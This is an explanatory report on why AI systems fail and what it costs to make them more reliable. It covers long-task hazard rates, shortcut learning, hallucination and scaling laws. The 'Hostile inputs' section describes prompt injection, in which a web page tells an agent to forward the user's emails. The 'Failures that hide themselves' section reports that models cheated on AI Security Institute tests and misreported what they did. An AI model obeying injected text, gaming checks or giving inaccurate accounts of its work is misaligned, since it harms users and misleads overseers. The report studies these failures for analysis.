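A hazard that seems to fall may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, and half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, while the other half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent's average success rate drops from 75% on 10-minute tasks to 62% on 20-minute tasks, but only from 47% on 100-minute tasks to 44% on 200-minute tasks. From the averages alone, the hazard would seem to fall as a task goes on, but the decline slows because the agent already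 fails nearly all the hard tasks at 100 minutes, so longer tasks lower the average only slightly.

Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the horizon curve cannot rule it out. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, a mixture of constant hazards or a mixture of rising hazards can produce exactly the same logistic curve.

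Repeated attempts at the same task show whether an agent fails at random or consistently fails particular tasks. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time). GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on six out of six attempts for only about one task in 64.

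This clustering helps a firm that can tell the kinds of task apart in advance. It could give the agent the dependable third and give people the hopeless third, where the agent's retries would only waste time. But six successes in a row do not show that an agent is 99% reliable, because one with a 90% chance on each attempt would manage that more than half the time.

Zhao also used METR's repeated attempts to look for changes in the hazard within a task. Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls. For some leading models, Zhao found evidence that it rises, though this result did not hold for every selection of tasks. This result also assumes that the opening part of a long task is no harder than a short task, an assumption that cannot be checked with METR's data.

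The people in METR's tests also did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. About half succeeded on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, under 1% would then succeed on 12-hour tasks, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also warned that the result could come from averaging people of different ability, which distorts the curve just as averaging easy and hard tasks does.

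### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Agents repair some of their errors. METR's staff read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the later model was markedly better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed.

A mistake can also make the next one more likely, in which case the simple formula is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, made a mistake in more than half of its runs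 within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models remained nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation did not explain their decline. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a string of errors may be another error.

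Reasoning before each answer stopped earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned this way were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Telling the other models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5 would be right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then account for an eighteenfold difference in task length. The researchers caution that real tasks offer many more possible actions and sources of error, so doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for doing long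 tasks.

A year later, Zhao found that reasoning models can still make more errors on the same opening steps when the task is longer. The experiment used chains of small calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Every 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain, so the opening steps were identical. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain continued to step 96.

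Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The start of a long task can therefore be harder than a short task, contrary to the assumption behind the reanalysis of METR's data. These were artificial calculations on two small models, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in office work. But a firm that extrapolates from an agent's error rate on short jobs may underestimate how often the agent will fail on long ones.

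Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, and the model's error rate fell back to the level of a short chain. A firm could likewise divide a long job into short ones if it can confirm each intermediate result before the agent continues. How much that helps depends on the cost of each check, which can be low enough even for very long tasks. For example, one research team completed a million-step puzzle without an error by having copies of a model vote on every step.

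## Why do learning systems fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Shorter jobs give an agent fewer chances to go wrong, but they don't help with tasks it fails every time. Some of those tasks are too hard for it. Others are easy for a person, but the agent fails because the input differs from its training examples in a way most people would ignore.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no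 better than chance, because it had learned to tell stars from moons by their position.

No training picture could have shown that position was the wrong rule. Real data contains similar accidents. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there. Collecting more data does not necessarily help, because most new pictures of cows will also show them on grass.

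Language models can learn to use grammar as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts in which each topic had its own sentence structure. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual structure, but only 40% in a structure taken from another topic. A model one-thirteenth the size lost about as much accuracy. The largest model also gave the answer it had been trained to give 93% of the time when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, which suggests that it relied heavily on the grammar.

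Shaib and colleagues built the shortcut into the data, so their experiment shows that language models can learn such a shortcut but doesn't measure how often they do. They also found signs of the same shortcut in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they didn't test any models that reason before answering.

Newer models have failed on a question that spread on social media in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of 53 models answered correctly in repeated trials.

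To see why, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. Driving is the right answer at any distance, but each model's preference for walking faded gradually as the distance grew, much as it did when the errand was to buy coffee. Six of the seven recommended walking at short distances. The seventh recommended driving, but its preference for walking faded in the same way, and it was right mainly because it was less inclined to recommend walking anywhere.

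A model can therefore answer correctly while relying on a shortcut. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a heavy couch to a lamp, removes an unstated obstacle and reverses the correct answer. They counted how often each model chose the option that takes the obstacle into account.

| | Obstacle present (right choice) | Obstacle removed (wrong choice) |
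|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first, ahead of people as well as the other models, on a test with only the first kind of question. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because questions were also selected based on the raters' agreement. The car-wash type of question, in which something has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models chose correctly on these 73% of the time on average, against at least 92% for other kinds of obstacle. Telling models to think step by step, or to list what the goal requires, barely helped. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a clear improvement, of about four percentage points.

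### Equal scores, different behaviour

A network could have passed the original star test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and no one could have told which from its score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call training *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere.

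Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the seed for the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated pictures. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also differed more in performance on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from their training data.

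Flaws in the data cannot alone explain these differences, since every copy learned from the same data. Pan and colleagues' warning that changing a model can invalidate earlier evidence therefore applies even when its benchmark scores stay the same. A firm may not know when its supplier has made such a change. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood's article about running machine learning systems, warns that the model behind a name such as "GPT-4o" can change within hours.

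A large language model can cost millions of dollars to train, so researchers are unlikely to train 50 of them to repeat the experiment. Li and colleagues' results offer a looser comparison. DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within about two points of each other when the obstacle was present, but Sonnet made nearly twice as many mistakes when it was absent. The two models come from different companies and learned from different data, so underspecification is only one possible reason for the difference.

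### Why the failures are hard to foresee

People often judge ability by the difficulty of the tasks someone can do, which can mislead them about models. A person who can write a compiler can presumably also follow a rope through a tangle by eye, but a model that codes well may not be able to. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ActiveVision, a set of 85 visual puzzles that included following a rope in this way and counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Claude Fable 5 topped most rankings for reasoning and coding in July 2026, yet it solved only 3.5% of the puzzles. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

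The researchers suspect that models take in a picture once and then reason from something like a summary, whereas people keep looking back at the picture. The researchers designed the puzzles so that no short description of the picture would contain the answer. Coding agents that wrote their own image-analysis programs solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the puzzles, but they often failed to notice when those programs made errors.

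Researchers call this unevenness *jagged* capability. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reproduces it in small networks, whose inner workings are easier to study. The networks were almost perfect on natural inputs, but on specially constructed ones their predicted probabilities could be off by about 25 percentage points. The main task required them to work out an intermediate quantity, which they learned to do only roughly. Many of their errors fell near the boundaries between that quantity's categories, where a rough estimate is most likely to be wrong. This explains only part of the failures, and large language models may differ.

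Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that users feel this unevenness more than average scores suggest. He compares an AI system to a bridge, where the supports are what the system knows and the spans are the gaps between them. If the spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is dangerous, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should therefore stay off the bridge, even though its average span is only 5 metres.

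Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the span under the walker would average 3.4 metres over the journey, so the walker could cross. The long spans would still be four times the length of the short ones and take up 80% of the journey. Similarly, in Gans's model, larger AI systems become more reliable, but their reliability does not become more even.

The arithmetic assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Common tasks probably have more training data. If so, users meet the gaps less often than Gans's example implies, but may be less prepared when they do.

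AI would become useful much sooner if users could tell which tasks it does reliably, because they could use it for those and avoid the rest. They rarely can. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Experience helps, but he shows that it can be slow to accumulate when there are many kinds of task. Human specialists can often warn others when a task is beyond them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that they typically have a knowledge of their own limits that current models lack.

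### Why models sound sure when they are wrong

If an AI system flagged the cases it was unsure about, a firm could send them to a person. But language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts in the text follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so a model that has never read the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues relate guessing of this kind to a simpler problem, which is telling true statements from false ones. They treat the model as judging a statement true if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

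error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The misjudged share is measured on a set of statements, half true and half false. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and wrong answers. A birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures poor *calibration*, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It is usually small after pretraining. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones.

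For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others never appear.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But companies also train models to do well on benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for that answer and one gives partial credit. A guess has some chance of earning a point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

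OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini is more accurate by two percentage points but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With *t* at 0.5, a mistake loses one point, and over 100 questions the newer model would score −4 and the older one −51. In the break-even conditions, an ordinary benchmark corresponds to setting *L*, the loss from an uncaught error, to zero. Even the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so abstaining as often as it did would not be enough for unsupervised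 work of this kind.

Other researchers have argued that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else. Few firms would find such a system useful.

Changing the scoring would not remove every confident error. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), another cause is that people who rate answers during training prefer ones that agree with them. Models also learn shortcuts. In experiments described in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), accidental associations in the training data led models to repeat the same false answer with high confidence. Methods that look for low confidence or inconsistent answers missed these errors, and larger models had the same problem. A penalty for guessing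 would do little to prevent such errors, because the model assigns high confidence to the false answer.

### Hostile inputs

Some people look for a system's weaknesses on purpose. Cummings describes researchers who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a vision system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. With language models, an attacker can use ordinary words. An agent comparing hotel prices may open a web page containing an instruction to forward its user's emails. The agent receives both the user's request and the page as text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read. Engineers call this kind of attack *injection*.

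A firm cannot use its system's error rate on ordinary inputs to estimate the risk of deliberate misuse. Suppose one wording in a million makes the retailer's system pay a refund it should refuse. Honest customers will almost never use that wording, but a dishonest one who finds it can use it repeatedly and tell others. The chance of failure then depends on how hard people search for such wordings and how much they stand to gain, and both tend to increase as the system is allowed to do more.

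Training an agent to resist these attacks can create new failures. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) finds that such training taught models to react to superficial signs of an attack and could destroy basic abilities. Some agents failed at the first step of a task, before they had read any outside material that could contain an attack.

### Failures that hide themselves

In the refund example, reviewers caught 90% of the machine's errors, which assumes that most errors are recognizable. If its errors were plausible enough that reviewers caught only half, the saving from the reviewed machine would fall from $4.50 a task to 50 cents, even though its error rate stayed at 5%.

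An agent can hide a failure by cheating, for example by altering a test so that a broken program passes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI gave models cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden "flag" within set limits. Every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

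Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for checking its actions. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules, but a reviewer who relied on their answers would still be misled.

Newer models did not clearly cheat less. The Next Web reports cheating rates in cybersecurity tests of 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating in everyday office work could be rarer or more common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI attributes much of the cheating to how companies train their models, not only to how capable the models are. Cheating may have the same origin as the star and moon shortcut. If a forbidden method earns as much reward in training as an honest one,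 training does not favour the honest one.

An agent can also follow the rules and still report a success it did not achieve, for instance because it missed its own mistake. The coding agents in the ActiveVision test often missed theirs. A manager who read only the report would be too optimistic, and finding the mistake could mean repeating the work.

Many firms would miss their models' failures even if nobody hid them. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of machine learning practitioners did not monitor how well their models performed in use.

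### Has broad training solved the problem?

Much of the classic evidence on brittleness comes from small models trained on narrow data. Today's leading models learn from a large part of the internet, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them, and one could argue that this has removed most of the problem.

D'Amour and colleagues compared two image classifiers, the larger of which had first learned from a much bigger collection of pictures. The larger model was more accurate on pixelated pictures (55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller model) and on low-contrast pictures (46.2%, compared with 9.1%). It still did far worse on both than on ordinary pictures, where its accuracy was 86.2%. On low-contrast pictures, separately trained copies of the larger model also differed from one another more than copies of the smaller model did.

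Reasoning before answering has removed other failures. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter first, counts reliably.

The best evidence for the objection comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% when its software preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Cummings's 2021 argument that machine learning fundamentally lacked the kind of reasoning that lets people cope with new situations no longer holds in general.

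The games have exact rules, and GPT-6 Astra did well partly by writing those rules down as logic. A customer's complaint or a photograph of a damaged car is harder to reduce to logic. The ActiveVision puzzles are also hard to put into words, and the best models in July 2026 failed nine in ten of them. That test predates GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

High scores can also come from familiarity with the test. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models did better on public mathematics problems than on equivalent unpublished ones, especially when they were more likely to reproduce the public problems word for word. A model that scores well because it has seen the test may still fail when a customer rewords a request, or in a case that rarely appears in any training data.

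Broad training has helped least where machines must act in the physical world. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

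## What does each further cut in the error rate cost?

Developers can usually reduce a model's error rate by making it larger and training it on more data. The error rate tends to fall along a regular curve, and the curve's steepness determines whether another tenfold cut is expensive or out of reach.

### The power law

Let *N* be the amount of training data or of *compute*, the number of calculations that training takes. Error often falls as a power of *N*:

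error = *kN*^(−α),

where *k* is a constant and the exponent α sets how steeply error falls. A tenfold cut in the error rate then takes 10^(1/α) times as much data or compute. That is 100 times as much if α is 0.5, about 720 times if it is 0.35, and ten billion times if it is 0.1. Every nine multiplies the requirement by the same factor. With α at 0.5, a model that reached 99% accuracy after a million examples would need 100 million for 99.9% and ten billion for 99.99%.

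*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured these curves by training models on larger and larger portions of the same data sets. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35.

| Task and type of error | Exponent α | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures: right label not among five guesses | 0.488 | 110 times |
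| Pictures: best guess wrong | 0.309 | 1,700 times |
| Speech: wrong characters | 0.299 | 2,200 times |
| Translation: wrong tokens | 0.128 | 65 million times |

The speech data contained 11,940 hours of recordings. If the curve continued unchanged, a further tenfold cut in errors would take about 26 million hours, or 3,000 years of continuous speech. For images, the error rates for the top label and for the top five labels come from the same models. Each tenfold cut in errors takes far less extra data for a firm whose staff pick from a shortlist of five labels than for one that acts on the top label.

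Hestness and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, partly because some training examples are mislabeled. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues more generally that every task has a ceiling, which depends on how fully the available information determines the answer. For example, if a customer requests a refund without saying which of two orders it is for, a model can find out by asking the customer but not through more training.

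### Predicting words and completing tasks

The best-known scaling laws for language models describe *loss*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls as a power law, with exponents of about 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) added a constant for the part of the loss that no model could remove, and found that the remaining loss fell faster, with exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data.

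At a scaling exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) calls this unsustainable. It argues that steeper exponents like Hoffmann's don't help, because the constant term, the part of the loss that more resources don't reduce, soon makes up most of the total. This argument is a poor guide to reliability, since much of the constant exists because a sentence can continue in several good ways, and a model that is unsure whether the next word is "tea" or "coffee" has not made a mistake.

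A model with lower loss doesn't always do better work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others.

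Some researchers have therefore measured task success directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. They found that accuracy *Q* depends on compute *C* roughly as

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α.

At high accuracy, −ln *Q* is almost equal to the error rate (at 99% accuracy it is 0.01005), so if the formula still held there, the error rate would also follow a power law. The formula predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within about two percentage points on average. That is precise enough to help a laboratory plan a training run, but not to distinguish 98% accuracy from 99.9%. The formula also assumes that perfect accuracy is possible.

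Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a family of older open models on school mathematics problems and measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They fitted power laws relating −ln(pass@*k*) to compute. With one attempt, the exponent was about 0.12 and the fitted curve levelled off at roughly 14% success. With 10,000 attempts, the exponent was about 0.375 and the curve did not level off. Going by the exponents alone, a tenfold cut in −ln(pass@*k*) would take about 180 million times the compute with one attempt, but only 460 times with 10,000. The steeper curve is useful only to a firm that can pick out the right answer from thousands of wrong ones, and not for tasks such as sending payments, where an agent has one attempt.

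The apparent limit of 14% was probably specific to those models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model with about five times the compute of Schaeffer's largest solved 25.9% of the problems in the same collection. An ordinary forecast, based on models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute, was 13 percentage points too low. The researchers cut the forecast's error to under three points by giving the small models varying amounts of help and estimating how a larger model would do without any.

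None of these studies followed a model from 99% to 99.9% on single attempts, so the exponent that matters most for unsupervised work is still unknown.

### Why rare cases cost so much

Suppose a road hazard appears once in 10 million miles, and a car needs 100 examples to learn to handle it. Collecting them takes a billion miles, more than three times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had travelled by June 2026. One such hazard hardly matters, but if there are 1,000 different hazards, each that rare, a car will meet one every 10,000 miles on average.

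The work needed for each tenfold cut in failures depends on how quickly the causes of failure get rarer. Suppose the second most common cause is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. Fixing the six most common causes removes 90% of failures. Removing 99% takes 61 fixes, and removing 99.9% takes 608. The 608th cause is about 100 times rarer than the 61st, so engineers who find causes by driving until they occur have to drive about 100 times as far for each tenfold cut. The failure rate then follows a power law in distance driven, with an exponent of 0.5. Such long tails may explain some of the curves researchers have measured.

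*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) showed mathematically why a model has to memorise such cases. If the training data contains a single picture of some unusual vehicle, the model has no way to determine whether the picture is typical of its kind or mislabelled. A model that ignored the picture and fitted only general rules would get similar vehicles wrong in use. When rare kinds together make up a large share of all cases, a model can only approach the best possible accuracy by fitting these one-off examples as well. The birthdays that language models get wrong are an extreme case, because they follow no rule.

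However, general knowledge is enough to handle many rare cases. A model that has read about floods and seen pictures of them may not need 100 examples of a flooded road. The long-tail argument is therefore strongest for narrow systems that learn only from their own task's data.

### Does every nine take the same amount of work?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work", and that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. He roughly recalled Tesla going through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. He expects production software to be similar, because one bad mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

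Alyssavance gave much the same estimate from experience, and Rabanser and colleagues expect something similar for agents. On a power law, though, each nine needs many times more data than the one before. The estimate and the power law can both be true if resources keep growing. If a company's data and compute quadruple every year, each nine takes 3.3 years at an exponent of 0.5, 5.5 years at 0.3 and 17 years at 0.1, however many nines it already has. The cost would multiply with each nine, so progress would slow once the company could no longer afford the growth.

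If Tesla's resources had quadrupled every year, its pace would have required an exponent between about 0.66 and 1, steeper than any in Hestness's table. Its resources may have grown faster than that. Its engineers could also have found and fixed particular failures rather than relying on more data.

Targeted repair can keep the work per nine constant if each successive cause of failure is much rarer than the last. When each cause is half as common as the one before, four fixes remove 90% of failures, seven remove 99% and ten remove 99.9%, so each further nine takes three more fixes. In the earlier example, where the frequency of causes fell more slowly, each nine took ten times as many fixes as the one before. Karpathy's rule therefore depends on how failures are distributed as well as on engineering, and it may hold in one trade but not in another.

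Progress has been slower in office work so far. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, estimate that the average failure rate on text-based tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, a tenfold cut would take seven to nine years.

Patel objected that self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have, so giving a model a new job is more like taking a working driverless car to another city. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and he doubted that they generalise as well as the comparison requires. But he agreed that software is much easier to change and copy than anything physical.

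### Why long tasks teach models slowly

More data also helps less when each example takes a long time to produce. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defines the *effective horizon length* as how much experience a model needs before it is possible to tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, while one that runs a marketing campaign might get none for weeks. In Cotra's estimates, training compute is the number of examples multiplied by the horizon length and by the compute for each second of experience. For the same number of examples, a horizon ten times as long therefore requires ten times as much compute.

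Karpathy ran into this problem in an early project at OpenAI, where agents tried to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents acted with little direction and reached a reward so rarely that they could not learn. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which gives them a good deal of knowledge about what to do.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025), Ord estimated how much less information a model gains per unit of compute from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. Late in pretraining, each token gives a model about three bits of new information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem and then learn only whether the answer was right, which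 is at most one bit. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guessed that an attempt uses about a million tokens. If so, the most a model can learn from such tasks per unit of compute is around a millionth of what it could learn in pretraining.

High reliability makes this worse, because a pass-or-fail result carries less information when it is nearly always the same. It carries a full bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.08 bits at 99% success and 0.011 bits at 99.9%. At a million tokens per attempt, a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time produces about one failure to learn from per billion tokens.

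These figures are upper limits on information, and some information is more useful than the rest. A coding agent gains more from learning whether its program worked than from learning the exact wording of a stranger's comment online. Trainers can also give credit for partial success, which provides more feedback per attempt. Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is its narrowness, since it improves the skills that developers choose to train but does less for others.

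### Cheaper ways to cut errors

Simulation can supply examples from the long tail of rare hazards. If a hazard occurs once every 10 million miles on real roads, a simulator can stage it every ten miles, so 100 examples take 1,000 simulated miles instead of a billion real ones. Ord points to DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari games, which quickly became far better than people by practising inside the games. But the Go program could not have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. Go also has exact rules, whereas a road simulator only approximates the world, and its designers have to know about a hazard before they can include it.

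Developers can also choose or create their training data. Krajewski and colleagues found that models trained only on ordinary web text did no better than chance at code and mathematics, but improved predictably when the training data included both. Models can write additional examples, but this can make the cases a developer lacks even scarcer. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that models trained on earlier models' output lose the rare cases first.

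Training on tasks that a computer can check has greatly improved models' performance in mathematics and software. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* reports, from OpenAI's published charts, that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised scores on a competition mathematics test from about 26% to 88%. The increase was cheap because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million, so he expected the cheap gains to end soon.

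METR's time horizons kept growing after that forecast. That doesn't settle whether Ord was right about reinforcement learning, since laboratories rarely publish how much of it they use. Reinforcement learning also depends on a good automatic check, because if the check has a loophole, training can reward cheating of the kind that AISI found.

A developer can instead let the model work longer on each answer. Ord found that using 100 times as much compute per answer typically raises scores from about 20% to 80%. The same gain takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If success follows a logistic curve, raising the score from 80% to 99% would take roughly 200 times as much compute per answer, and reaching 99.9% would take another 46 times as much. An answer that costs one cent at 80% would then cost about $2 at 99% and $96 at 99.9%, compared with $1.50 for a human review in the refund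 example.

This extrapolates far beyond Ord's data, and on some tasks scores level off below 80%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls fast, and that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. Even after a tenfold drop in price, the 99.9% answer would still cost nearly $10. The firm would pay that for every task, whereas it can spread the cost of training over all of them.

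Repeated attempts help most on tasks that the model can already do fairly often. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the failure rate across a whole set of problems falls more slowly, as a power law. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts at easy problems and on one attempt in 1,000 at hard ones. After ten attempts at each problem, about 0.1% of the easy problems and 99% of the hard ones remain unsolved.

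Better algorithms are worth more when the curve is shallow. If α is 0.1, a method that halves the error at every dataset size reduces it as much as 1,024 times the data would. Hestness and colleagues found that a different training procedure lowered the loss of one type of language model by only about 5%, but at that model's exponent, the same reduction would have taken about 70% more data.

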